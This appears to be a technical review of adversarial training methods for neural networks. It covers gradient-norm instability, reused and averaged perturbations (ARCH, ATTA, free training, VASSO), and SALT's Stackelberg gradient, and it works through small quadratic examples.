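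The search direction can also change sharply from one step to the next when the parameters are fixed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between successive input gradients along the path of a PGD attack. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for a network trained with a radius of 0.1, but 0.20 for a network trained with a radius of 0.2. The similarity rose later in the search. In the second network, the final direction of a search of only a few steps would therefore depend heavily on where it stopped.

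The late rise in variance is hard to explain if changing parameters cause the instability. Dabouei and colleagues estimated the variance among examples, which can exist even when the parameters are fixed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also makes each update smaller, unless the gradients grow tenfold. If parameter changes were the main cause, the gradients should have become less variable after the cut, but they did so only in ordinary training.

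In Li and colleagues' TRADES experiments, a lower learning rate removed the instability, which is some evidence that changing parameters cause it. But smaller steps also reduce the effect of sampling noise on the parameters, so this result doesn't identify the cause either.

### Reused perturbations and random noise

Gradient norms fluctuated much less under ARCH, which reuses perturbations, than under SMART, which computes new ones. This is the main evidence that changing parameters cause the instability. However, reusing perturbations removes both the dependence on the current parameters and the fresh random start, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

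Reused perturbations are also weaker. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that stored perturbations may not be strong attacks on the current model. Because the KL penalty is roughly quadratic, halving the part of a perturbation that lies in the sensitive direction cuts the penalty and its gradient to about a quarter. These smaller gradients could by themselves produce smaller swings. SMART also has its second penalty, which the ARCH objective lacks.

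R3F is the greatest difficulty for the argument. Its random noise does not depend on the parameters, yet its gradient norms fluctuated more than SMART's. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to R3F using random noise instead of perturbations that depend on the data. But earlier in the paper, they say perturbations vary so much partly because they depend on the data. Each statement could be true of a different kind of variation, but the paper doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

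It is also unclear whether fresh noise would cause large swings in batches of this size. If the penalty for a sentence is sensitive to only one direction in the embedding, Gaussian noise gives it a standard deviation of about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over 2,500 similar sentences reduces the standard deviation to about 3% of the mean. Noise could have a larger effect if a few sentences accounted for most of the batch's penalty.

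Another possibility, though the translation scores count against it, is that the noise did little and R3F behaved much like ordinary training. A 25-token sentence with 512 numbers per token has 12,800 coordinates. If only one direction matters, random noise of the same length as the worst perturbation produces on average 1/12,800 of its penalty. If R3F did behave like ordinary training, SMART's optimized perturbations would have made the gradients steadier than those of an unperturbed model. But on English–Vietnamese, R3F raised the standard BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.6, about the same as SMART's 31.5, so the noise did affect training. Gradient norms from an unperturbed run would have settled whether R3F's gradients resembled those of ordinary training.

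### Random perturbations and curvature

Feng and Paudice ran a control that comes closer to separating the effect of changing perturbations from the effect of harmful ones. Because adversarial perturbations change at every update, the network always trains on a slightly different loss. To test whether this alone explained why sharpness first rose and then oscillated downwards, they replaced the adversarial perturbations in a convolutional network with small random ones, drawn anew at every iteration. Sharpness then behaved much as in ordinary training.

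The experiments were small. Each update used the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with a squared-error loss. The adversarial runs used $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2 to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, at most half the usual radius. The two-stage pattern in the adversarial runs also appeared in three other architectures, with $\ell_2$ limits, with PGD instead of a single-step search, and on SVHN.

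The control weakens Zuo and colleagues' intuition that training becomes unstable because the model sees different noisy data each time, since random perturbations also change the data each time. But unlike adversarial perturbations, random ones don't depend on the parameters, and they also do much less harm. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters. Feng and Paudice also leave it unclear whether the random perturbations were used in the parameter updates or only to measure sharpness along an ordinary training run. If they were used only for measurement, the control would provide little evidence about how noise affects training.

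To explain the falling sharpness, Feng and Paudice analyse a model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, that predicts $(u+\delta)v$ for a target of 0, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without a perturbation, the loss is zero whenever $u$ or $v$ is zero, and gradient descent from their chosen starting points ends near $u=0$ with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. With a perturbation, the worst-case $\delta$ has the same sign as $u$, so the loss depends on $(|u|+\varepsilon)|v|$ and is zero only at $v=0$. Once the errors are small, each update multiplies $v$ by $1-\eta(|u|+\varepsilon)^2$, which drives it to zero. The sharpness falls to the order of $\eta+\varepsilon^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the sharpness is then 0.02 times some constant, while $2/\eta$ is 200.

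This model explains the decline but not the contrast with random noise. If $\delta$ were $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, each small-error update would multiply $v$ by $1-\eta(u+\delta)^2$, which would also shrink it towards zero. The model has only one input, so random noise always lies along the sensitive direction. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, most of the noise lies in other directions, which may be why it left the network's sharpness almost unchanged.

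### How attacks enlarge the differences between examples

Attacks can make gradients more variable even when the parameters stand still, because they affect some examples more than others. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive an exponential version of this effect. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct one of two labels, so that $1-p$ is its error. Each ascent step lowers the score of the correct label, which raises the error. If steps are proportional to the gradient, a larger error makes the next step longer. Over many tiny steps, the error grows by a factor of

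$$e^{A},\qquad A=\beta\,H\,\|w\|^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size times the number of steps, $w$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and $H=p(1-p)$ is the curvature of the loss in the score, which is greatest for uncertain predictions. One part of the parameter gradient grows by a factor of $e^A$. Another grows in proportion to $e^{2A}-e^A$, because it multiplies the enlarged error by the perturbation, which has also grown.

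The derivation assumes that the attack doesn't switch ReLU units on or off, so the score is linear in the input. It treats classification into many classes as a choice between the two most likely, and it places no limit on the length of the perturbation. It also holds $H$ fixed, even though an attack changes $p$.

That restriction matters for strong attacks. With $\beta\|w\|^2=8$, the formula multiplies the error by 7.4 for an example with $p=0.5$ and by 1.08 for one with $p=0.99$. But the error can't exceed 1, so an error of 0.5 can at most double. Following the ascent exactly gives factors of 2.0 and 1.09. Uncertain examples still gain influence, but far less than under the exponential formula. Cheng and colleagues allow for this in some of their tests by recalculating $H$ and $w$ at every step.

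Those tests used the MNIST digits. Across 16 networks, the formula for an adversarial example's additional effect on the input gradient differed from the measured effect by 9.7% on average. In two larger networks, examples with higher $A$ had more influence on the parameter gradient, and the average additional gradient pointed mainly in their direction. A later version, *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), presents the theory more cautiously, as approximate dynamics in a simple setting.

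Most adversarial training uses attacks such as PGD instead of the one in the formula. PGD normalizes the gradient or takes its sign, so a larger error doesn't lengthen the next step. Cheng and colleagues show that normalization reduces the imbalance. With normalization, the most influential examples are those with large input gradients and on which the network is moderately confident.

Lee and colleagues' theorem for logistic regression suits this case better, because the perturbation lowers every score by the same amount. They assume a weight vector of length 1 and two correctly classified examples, a hard one with score $d_1$ and an easy one with score $d_2$. They also assume that the hard example has the larger gradient both with and without the attack. If the attack lowers each score by less than $(d_1+d_2)/2$, it widens the gap between the two examples' gradient norms.

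If we ignore the length of the inputs, the gap is widest at exactly that limit. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.5 and 5, the gap in error is 0.60 when the attack lowers both scores by 1 and 0.81 when it lowers them by 2.75. The gap shrinks to 0.49 when the attack lowers them by 5, because the hard example's error is already close to 1 while the easy example's is still rising.

The two theories differ on relative size. In the unlimited attack above, the ratio of the uncertain example's error to the confident example's rises from 50 to 92. With a fixed reduction in the scores, this ratio falls, as in the earlier example. Dabouei and colleagues' figures fit the fixed reduction better, since variance rose with the radius but fell relative to the squared mean norm.

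Lee and colleagues also compared clean and adversarial versions of the same CIFAR-10 images within a single adversarially trained network. The attack raised the network's error much more on hard images than on easy ones. Changing parameters can't explain this difference, because it was measured within one trained network.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sensitive the gradient is to the parameters. They took an adversarial example, updated a layer's weights, and measured how much the gradient on that example changed per unit of weight change. It usually changed much more than the gradient on the clean image did after an ordinary update. They kept the perturbation fixed, so the extra sensitivity did not come from recomputing it.

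### The missing controls

The comparisons so far cover only some of the combinations needed to isolate the effect of changing parameters:

| Perturbation at each update | Depends on current parameters | Fresh randomness | Gradient norms in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Not reported |
| New random noise (R3F) | No | Yes | Largest fluctuation |
| Random noise drawn once per example and reused | No | No | Not tested |
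| New search on a frozen copy of the model, random start | No | Yes | Not tested |
| New search on the current model, same start each time | Yes | No | Not tested |
| New search on the current model, random start (SMART) | Yes | Yes | Less than R3F |
| Stored search result (ARCH) | Only when refreshed | Only when refreshed | Smallest fluctuation |

Reusing random noise is the most informative experiment to add. If it steadied the gradients relative to R3F as much as ARCH did relative to SMART, reuse itself would probably explain ARCH's steadier gradients. A second experiment could search for harmful perturbations on a frozen copy of the model, so that they don't depend on the current parameters. If the gradient norms still fluctuated as much as SMART's, changing parameters would not be needed to explain the fluctuation. A third could start the search from the same point each time an example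 is visited, which would remove the randomness but keep the dependence on the parameters.

These runs would need perturbations of similar strength. Perturbations computed on a frozen copy lose their effect as the trained model moves away from that copy, just as stored ones do. Researchers could rescale the perturbations so that the average penalty is the same in every run, and compare coefficients of variation as well as raw norms. They would also have to include SMART's second penalty in every run or in none.

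A simpler control doesn't require a new training run. At several points during training, one could stop updating the parameters for an epoch while continuing to draw batches and search for perturbations. Any remaining fluctuation in the gradients would come from the choice of examples and the random starts of the search.

One could measure the effect of recomputing perturbations by calculating the gradient of a single batch three times at fixed parameters: with the perturbations from the previous epoch, with new ones, and with new ones from a different random start. The distance between the two new gradients measures the effect of randomness. If the old gradient is no further from the new ones than they are from each other, changing parameters have added nothing to that effect.

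## Does reusing or averaging perturbations steady the gradients?

The plots of Zuo and colleagues show steadier gradient norms for ARCH, but reuse alone may or may not explain this. Storing perturbations changes their strength as well as their age, so the answer depends on the details of the algorithm.

### The ARCH algorithm

Let $T_c$ be the number of epochs between searches, and number the epochs from zero. ARCH then trains as follows.

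1. In epochs 0, $T_c$, $2T_c$ and so on, find a perturbation $\Delta_i$ for every sentence in the batch by $S$ steps of projected gradient ascent at the current parameters.
2. Mix it with the sentence's stored perturbation, if there is one, and store the result: $\delta_i \leftarrow \alpha\,\delta_i+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_i$.
3. In all other epochs, skip the search and look up the stored $\delta_i$.
4. In every epoch, hold $\delta_i$ fixed and take one gradient step on the task loss plus the weighted KL penalty.

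Each update computes the penalty at the current parameters, so only the perturbation is old. Staleness is the mismatch between the stored perturbation and the one a new search would find. In the translation experiments, $T_c$ was 15, so on the German–English data almost 1,000 updates passed between two searches for the same sentence. For the GLUE tasks, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs and searched for perturbations only in the first epoch, when the model had barely begun to adapt to the task.

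The moving average in step 2 barely changes the new perturbation. With $\alpha=0.01$, the setting for translation, the new perturbation gets 99% of the weight. Both perturbations have a length of at most 0.1, so mixing in the old one shifts the new one by at most 0.002. Zuo and colleagues report that removing the average lowered the translation score by about 0.3 points, while raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 made no difference. Such a small shift seems unlikely to matter, and with three runs per setting the drop may be chance.

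Heavier averaging could erase the perturbation, because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give nearly the same KL penalty. Two searches can therefore return opposite perturbations, which would cancel completely with $\alpha=0.5$.

### Borrowed perturbations

A stored perturbation takes up far more memory than its sentence because it contains an embedding vector for every word. Zuo and colleagues estimate that storing the perturbations for an English–German dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs would take about 100 gigabytes. ARCH therefore stores perturbations for only some sentences and constructs the rest from their nearest neighbours.

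Before training, the method represents each sentence by the average of its word embeddings and finds the $K$ stored sentences with the highest cosine similarity. In epochs without a search, it averages each neighbour's perturbation over that neighbour's words, averages the results over the $K$ neighbours, and adds the resulting vector to every word of the sentence. Because every word gets the same vector, the sentence and its neighbours can differ in length. For translation, Zuo and colleagues stored 10% of the perturbations and used a single neighbour, so 90% of sentences used a neighbour's perturbation in 14 out of 15 epochs.

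Averaging over words can make a borrowed perturbation much weaker. Suppose a stored perturbation is 0.1 long, spread evenly over 25 words. Another 25-word sentence receives a perturbation of the same length if the stored word vectors all point the same way. But if they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the borrowed perturbation is only about 0.02 long. Because the penalty is roughly quadratic, it could be as little as a twenty-fifth of its former size. If Zuo and colleagues used these settings for their gradient-norm plots, weaker perturbations could account for part of the steadiness.

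Borrowing perturbations did not lower translation quality. On German–English, storing 10% of the perturbations gave about the same score as storing all of them, and the model still did well when ARCH stored only 1%, for about 1,400 sentences. The number of neighbours made little difference. Choosing the neighbour at random lowered the score and made the results vary far more between runs, so a borrowed perturbation must carry some information about similar sentences. But training apparently doesn't need each sentence's own worst perturbation, which counts against the idea that ARCH works by giving the model time to adapt to that perturbation.

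Zuo and colleagues also varied the refresh interval. Searching every five epochs gave a lower translation score than their chosen interval, which they attribute to the model having too little time to adapt. Searching only once also gave a lower score, which they attribute to staleness. If changing perturbations cause gradient norms to fluctuate, the fluctuation should shrink as the interval grows. Zuo and colleagues could have tested this prediction with the same runs, but they report only the runs' translation scores.

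### What reuse saves

An update without a search needs two forward passes, one on the clean sentence and one on the perturbed sentence, and one backward pass. An update with a search needs $1+S$ of each. Averaged over $T_c$ epochs, ARCH therefore needs

$$2+\frac{S-1}{T_c}\ \text{forward passes and}\quad 1+\frac{S}{T_c}\ \text{backward passes per update.}$$

| Method | $S=2$, $T_c=10$: forward | backward | $S=3$, $T_c=15$: forward | backward |
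|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R3F (random noise) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ARCH | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.13 | 1.2 |
| SMART | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The first pair of settings corresponds to ten epochs of fine-tuning with a single two-step search, and the second to the translation experiments. Whatever explains the steadier gradients, ARCH was faster in practice. It took about 70% less time than SMART on German–English translation and about 50% less on a sentiment task. On the larger English–German dataset, it took 176 GPU hours, compared with 576 for SMART.

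### When reuse backfires

The quadratic loss from earlier, $\tfrac12\theta^2+3\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, shows how staleness can destabilize training. Its worst perturbation is $\delta^*=3\theta$. If we search for this perturbation again before every update and use a learning rate of 0.05, each update halves $\theta$.

Now suppose training starts at $\theta_0$, stores $\delta=3\theta_0$ and uses it for $k$ updates. Each update changes $\theta$ to $0.95\,\theta-0.45\,\theta_0$, so after $k$ of them

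$$\theta_k=(10\cdot 0.95^k-9)\,\theta_0 .$$

| Updates per search, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_k/\theta_0$ | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.43 | −0.85 | −1.26 | −3.01 |

A little reuse helps here, since two updates with the same perturbation bring $\theta$ almost exactly to the solution at zero. Training remains stable up to $k=4$. From $k=5$, $\theta$ is further from zero at each search than at the previous one, and on the opposite side, so training diverges. This happens because the loss has its minimum at $-9\theta_0$ instead of zero while $\delta$ stays at $3\theta_0$, and more updates move $\theta$ further towards that minimum. A lower learning rate allows longer reuse; at 0.025, training is stable up to $k=8$.

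This illustration has no perturbation radius, which in practice would bound the swings. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $k=5$, $\theta$ ends up oscillating between −0.38 and 0.38 forever, while the gradient norm stays between 2.8 and 3.4, with a coefficient of variation of only 0.07. With a new search before every update, both $\theta$ and the gradient would go to zero. The gradient norm can therefore be steady even when training makes no progress.

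ARCH's penalty is less prone to overshooting. For regression, Zuo and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the squared change in the prediction, which for a linear model $w\cdot x$ equals $(w\cdot\delta)^2$. With $\delta$ fixed, this is smallest when the model ignores the direction of $\delta$, so the penalty doesn't push the weights past that point. But the model may become sensitive in another direction. If the stored perturbation is (1, 0) and the weights have become (0.1, 2), the penalty is 0.01, whereas the worst perturbation of the same length would give 4.01. The stale penalty would then contribute very small gradients, which would steady the gradient norm without making the model smoother.

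### Continuing an attack instead of repeating it

A new search can also start from a stored perturbation. Zheng and colleagues do this in ATTA (Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples). At each visit to an image, ATTA loads the perturbation from the previous epoch, takes one or more ascent steps at the current parameters, trains on the result and stores it for the next epoch. The stored perturbation may lag behind the parameters, but the ascent steps correct it at each visit.

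In the quadratic example, this correction is enough. Suppose $\delta$ takes one ascent step before each update of $\theta$, moving a tenth of the way to its current worst value. Then $\theta$ overshoots zero and oscillates, but the oscillation shrinks by about 7.5% per update and training converges. It converges for smaller ascent steps too, only more slowly. (With real data many updates pass between two visits to an image, so neither this result nor the limit of four reuses carries over directly.)

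Starting from the old perturbation also limits how fast the perturbation can change. Zheng and colleagues used one ascent step per epoch, with a radius of 0.031 and a step of 0.015 for pixel values from 0 to 1. At that rate, a pixel's perturbation needs five epochs to move from one limit to the other. A new PGD search can make that change in one epoch. ARCH holds the perturbation fixed for many epochs and then lets it change abruptly.

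Zheng and colleagues had to solve two problems to make this work. First, training normally flips and crops images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with its image in the next epoch. ATTA undoes the flip or crop before storing the perturbation, which raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.6% to 51.0%. Turning off the random flips and crops instead gave 41.6%. Second, the parameters change rapidly early in training. To limit the effect of this, ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again from small random ones.

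Keeping the attack target fixed also helped. When Zheng and colleagues combined ATTA with TRADES, attacking the correct label gave 54.5% robust accuracy, compared with 52.1% for attacking the clean prediction, which changes as the model trains. ARCH's target also moves, so its stored perturbations may become outdated faster.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
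|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

Accumulating steps over epochs evidently makes a one-step attack much stronger. The gains over ten-step PGD are harder to interpret. The one-step PGD run took three times as long as the one-step ATTA run, although the two methods do almost the same work per update, so the runs must have differed in other settings, such as the number of epochs. Those settings could also explain some of the difference in robust accuracy.

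Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) developed a similar method in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. It adds one step of size $\varepsilon/n_1$ to each image's perturbation per epoch and returns to the original image after $n_2$ epochs. With $n_1=n_2=10$, the perturbation reaches full size just before the reset, so they recommend a larger $n_2$, such as 20, to use full-sized perturbations in about half the epochs. On CIFAR-10 their method took up to 76% less time than multi-step training and lost less than 3.8% in accuracy. Resetting all images in the same epoch weakens every perturbation at once, which could cause a dip in the gradient norm. Resetting different images in different epochs would spread out that effect.

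### "Free" adversarial training

ATTA reuses perturbations between epochs. The method that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, introduced reuses them within a batch. It trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and repeats these steps each time:

1. Run one backward pass at $x+\delta$, which gives the gradients with respect to both the parameters and the input.
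2. Move $\theta$ one step downhill.
3. Move each pixel of $\delta$ by the full radius $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the permitted range.

Dividing the number of epochs by $m$, the number of times each minibatch is replayed, keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. One backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, so searching for perturbations adds almost no training time. With $m=8$ on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues reached 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 785 minutes of training, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%.

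Free training uses stale perturbations in two ways. The input gradient in step 3 comes from the parameters before the update in step 2, so $\delta$ is always one update behind. The method also does not reset the perturbation between batches, as *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out, so the first update on each new batch uses perturbations computed for other images. With $m=8$, this affects one update in eight. Because $\delta$ starts at zero and moves in full-radius steps, each of its pixels can only be at $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$. When its gradient changes sign, a pixel at one limit needs two steps to reach the other.

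Recycling gradients can also destabilize training for reasons unrelated to staleness. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains image classifiers on clean and adversarial examples together, reports that simply adding the free method made training unstable. The suspected cause was batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages. The method used averages from the current batch for training but long-run averages for generating the attack, so the two gradients came from slightly different networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training, with a persistent perturbation, to train its robust models.

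### Does updating both at once make training more stable?

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, give a theoretical argument for simultaneous updates. By "stability" they mean, like Xiao and colleagues, that no single training example has much influence on the result. They assume a smooth loss, an $\ell_2$ radius and a learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/t$. For $T$ updates on $n$ examples, their bounds on the gap between training and test loss grow as

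$$\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}\ \text{for exact worst-case perturbations and}\quad \frac{T^{\lambda'/(\lambda'+1)}}{n}\ \text{for free training.}$$

The difference comes from how far perturbations can move. Take two training runs whose parameters are almost equal. The exact worst perturbations of the same image can still be $2\varepsilon$ apart, and this can happen with any of the $n$ images. In free training, $\delta$ results from at most $m$ ascent steps from a shared starting point, so two runs with similar parameters also have similar perturbations. (The analysis restarts $\delta$ at random for every batch, whereas the original method carries it over.)

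With $\lambda=\lambda'=1$ and $T=n=50{,}000$, the first expression equals 1 and the second 0.0045. But $\lambda'$ can be far larger than $\lambda$:

$$\lambda=\beta c,\qquad \lambda'=\beta c\,\big(1+\beta c/m+\alpha_\delta\,\varepsilon\,\psi\,\beta\big)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the loss, $c$ sets the learning rate, $\alpha_\delta$ is the ascent step size and $1/\psi$ is the smallest norm of the input gradient. Cheng, Fu and Farnia measured a lower limit of about 0.001 for this norm, which makes $\psi$ about 1,000. With $\beta=c=1$, $m=4$ and $\alpha_\delta\varepsilon=0.5$, $\lambda'$ is about 130 million, and the second expression is also practically 1. The theory therefore offers a reason why free training might generalize better, but no useful estimate of how much better.

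In their experiments, free training did have a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, a network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 95.1% on training images and 43.7% on test images. Free training with $m=8$ gave 55.6% and 48.2%. The gap shrank mostly because training accuracy fell, although test accuracy also rose by 4.5 points. Neither the bounds nor these accuracies measure how much the gradient norm varies from one update to the next.

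### When variety helps

Zuo and colleagues regard varied perturbations as a burden on training, but research on single-step adversarial training suggests otherwise. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of accuracy under PGD. They perturbed a collapsed network's inputs by different amounts along the direction of its training attack. The network was accurate at some perturbation sizes and failed at others, including sizes much smaller than the one used in training.

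Teymourian and colleagues argue that when perturbations have a fixed size and vary little in direction, a network can learn to resist them only at the few points they reach. Their method consistently prevented the collapse by drawing a random step size for every pixel at every update, up to a limit that depends on the curvature of the loss. ARCH could cause the same kind of overfitting because it trains on exactly the same perturbed sentence many times, but the risk is lower because it uses several ascent steps and is meant to improve accuracy on clean text. For robust image classifiers, continuing an attack seems safer than repeating it, since the perturbed image at least changes between training passes.

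### Averaging in a related min-max problem

The evidence for averaging is stronger in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which perturbs the parameters instead of the input. SAM searches for parameters whose loss stays low after the worst change of length $\rho$. It approximates that change by $\rho\,g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient on the current batch.

Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025), in *VASSO*, found that this perturbation is mostly noise. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, they measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 to 0.1 in the batch gradient, and simulations with similar noise gave perturbations spread almost uniformly over all directions. When they computed the perturbation on a different random batch from the one used for the update, SAM lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary training. Their remedy replaces $g$ with a moving average over batches:

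$$d_t=(1-\omega)\,d_{t-1}+\omega\,g_t,\qquad \text{perturbation}=\rho\,\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|}.$$

A smaller $\omega$ removes more noise but gives more weight to old gradients. If the noise is independent between batches and the true gradient drifts at a constant rate, the average has $\omega/(2-\omega)$ times the variance of a single gradient and lags the true gradient by $(1-\omega)/\omega$ updates. With $\omega=0.4$, the variance falls to a quarter and the lag is 1.5 updates; with $\omega=0.2$, they are a ninth and four updates. Li, Zhang and Giannakis prove an error bound with the same trade-off. As $\omega$ decreases, one term shrinks and another grows, though the second fades over a long training run.

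In experiments, successive perturbations were closer together under VASSO than under SAM. The gain in accuracy was small on clean data, from 96.6% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 with one network. It was much larger when 75% of the training labels were wrong, which made the gradients noisier. In that setting, SAM reached 75.4%, while VASSO reached 77.4% with $\omega=0.9$ and 85.0% with $\omega=0.2$, which averages more heavily.

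VASSO steadies only the perturbation. The parameter update still uses an ordinary batch gradient, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis say that they did not design the method to reduce noise in that gradient. The same idea is also harder to apply to adversarial training. SAM has one perturbation for the whole model, so gradients from different batches all estimate the same quantity. In adversarial training, each example has its own perturbation, which can be averaged only over successive visits to that example, and the parameters may change hundreds of times between visits. Averaging works well against sampling noise, but if the instability comes from parameters that keep changing, as Zuo and colleagues propose, averaging makes the perturbation more out of date.

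## Can the parameter update itself be made steadier?

Some methods change the parameter update itself, unlike those that reuse or average perturbations. They may add a term for how the perturbation responds to the parameters, limit the size of the gradient, or constrain the parameters or the perturbation radius. Limiting the gradient acts most directly on fluctuation and variance, but it does not remove the jumps in the worst-case loss.

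### Anticipating the perturbation

The usual parameter update treats the perturbation as a constant. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021), from the same group and year as ARCH, drops that assumption. Its method, SALT, treats the perturbation found by the search as a function of the parameters, $\delta^K(\theta)$, where $K$ is the number of ascent steps. In a Stackelberg game, which comes from economics, one firm (the leader) moves first and takes into account how a competitor (the follower) will respond. In SALT the model is the leader and the perturbation is the follower.

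The objective is the ordinary loss plus the KL penalty, which we can write as $\ell_v(\delta,\theta)$. SALT evaluates the penalty at the output of the search instead of at the true maximum. For one example, the chain rule then gives what Zuo and colleagues call the Stackelberg gradient:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{leader term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}}_{\text{interaction term}}$$

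Ordinary adversarial regularization uses only the leader term. To obtain the interaction term, SALT differentiates through every ascent step, a technique called unrolling. If we leave out the projection and write $J_k$ for $d\delta^k/d\theta$, an ascent step of size $\alpha$ changes it as follows:

$$J_k=J_{k-1}+\alpha\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\ell_v+\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\ell_v\,J_{k-1}\big),\qquad J_0=0.$$

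$J_0$ is zero because the random starting point does not depend on the parameters. The last term arises because later steps start from a point that has already moved.

The matrices of second derivatives are far too large to compute in full, but the update uses only their product with a single vector $v$. To approximate this product, one computes the parameter gradient at two perturbations, slightly to either side of the current one along $v$, and divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the perturbations. This takes two extra backward passes, so Zuo and colleagues consider the added computation small. Unrolling several ascent steps requires one such product per step.

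If the search finds an exact and unique maximum, which is the case Danskin's theorem covers, the interaction term is zero. The chain rule showed this earlier for a maximum inside the permitted region. At the edge of an $\ell_2$ region, the slope $\partial\ell_v/\partial\delta$ points straight outwards and the perturbation can only move along the edge, so the product of the slope and the movement is zero. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the product is also zero because each coordinate either stays at its limit or lies inside it and has zero slope. The interaction term therefore matters when the search stops early.

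The quadratic loss from earlier, $\tfrac12\theta^2+3\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, shows how quickly the term fades. Suppose $\theta=1$, the search starts at $\delta=0$, and $\alpha=0.5$. The worst perturbation is 3 and the gradient of the worst-case loss is 10.

| Ascent steps, $K$ | $\delta^K$ | Leader term | Interaction term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 1.69 | 9.44 |
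| 3 | 2.63 | 8.88 | 0.98 | 9.86 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 9.72 | 0.27 | 9.99 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 10.00 |

After one ascent step, the leader and interaction terms sum to 7.75, which equals the leader term after two steps. For this loss, unrolling $K$ steps gives exactly the same gradient as taking $2K$ steps and treating the result as a constant, so anticipation only substitutes for a longer search. It doesn't make the update steadier either, because with one ascent step the interaction term raises the curvature from 5.5 to 7.75, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.36 to 0.26.

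Zuo and colleagues motivate SALT by arguing that a small change in the perturbation may cause a large change in the parameters, whereas the ARCH paper attributes changes in the perturbations to changes in the parameters. Zuo and colleagues keep $K$ small because strong perturbations can hurt accuracy on clean text, and they report that one or two steps are enough. The interaction term is largest under these conditions.

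The evidence for SALT is task scores and losses. On German–English translation, SMART's score dropped steadily as the perturbation radius rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's held up over a wide range. On a sentiment task and a text-similarity task, SALT also reached a lower training loss than SMART. The translation result shows that SALT is less sensitive to the perturbation radius, which is chosen before training. SALT's gradient norms could still fluctuate as much as SMART's during training.

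Unrolling can also add noise. Zuo and colleagues note that later work found no consistent benefit from unrolling in generative adversarial networks. They suggest that differentiating through updates to a whole network makes the stochastic gradients very noisy. They expect this to be less of a problem in SALT because an embedding has far fewer dimensions than a network has parameters.

A further problem concerns the derivative itself. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, study searches in which every step brings the result closer to a unique solution by at least a factor $\rho<1$. The error in the unrolled derivative can grow during the first steps even while the solution improves. Their bound on this error after $k$ steps is

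$$\rho^k\,E_0+k\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,e_0,$$

where $E_0$ and $e_0$ are the initial errors in the derivative and the solution, and $\Gamma$ depends on how fast the derivatives of the search step change. With $\rho=0.9$, the factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ rises from 1 at the first step to 3.9 at the tenth and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 35. A search of two or three steps would stop while this part of the bound is still rising.

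This error matters for SALT only if the gradient is meant to estimate how the true maximum moves. Zuo and colleagues define their objective using the result of a $K$-step search, and the unrolled derivative is exact for that objective. Mehmood and colleagues reduce the error by leaving the early steps out of the differentiation, or by starting each search from the previous solution. ATTA already starts its searches that way, although it doesn't differentiate through them. The theory also requires a smooth, deterministic search with a single solution, and PGD on a neural network doesn't meet those conditions.

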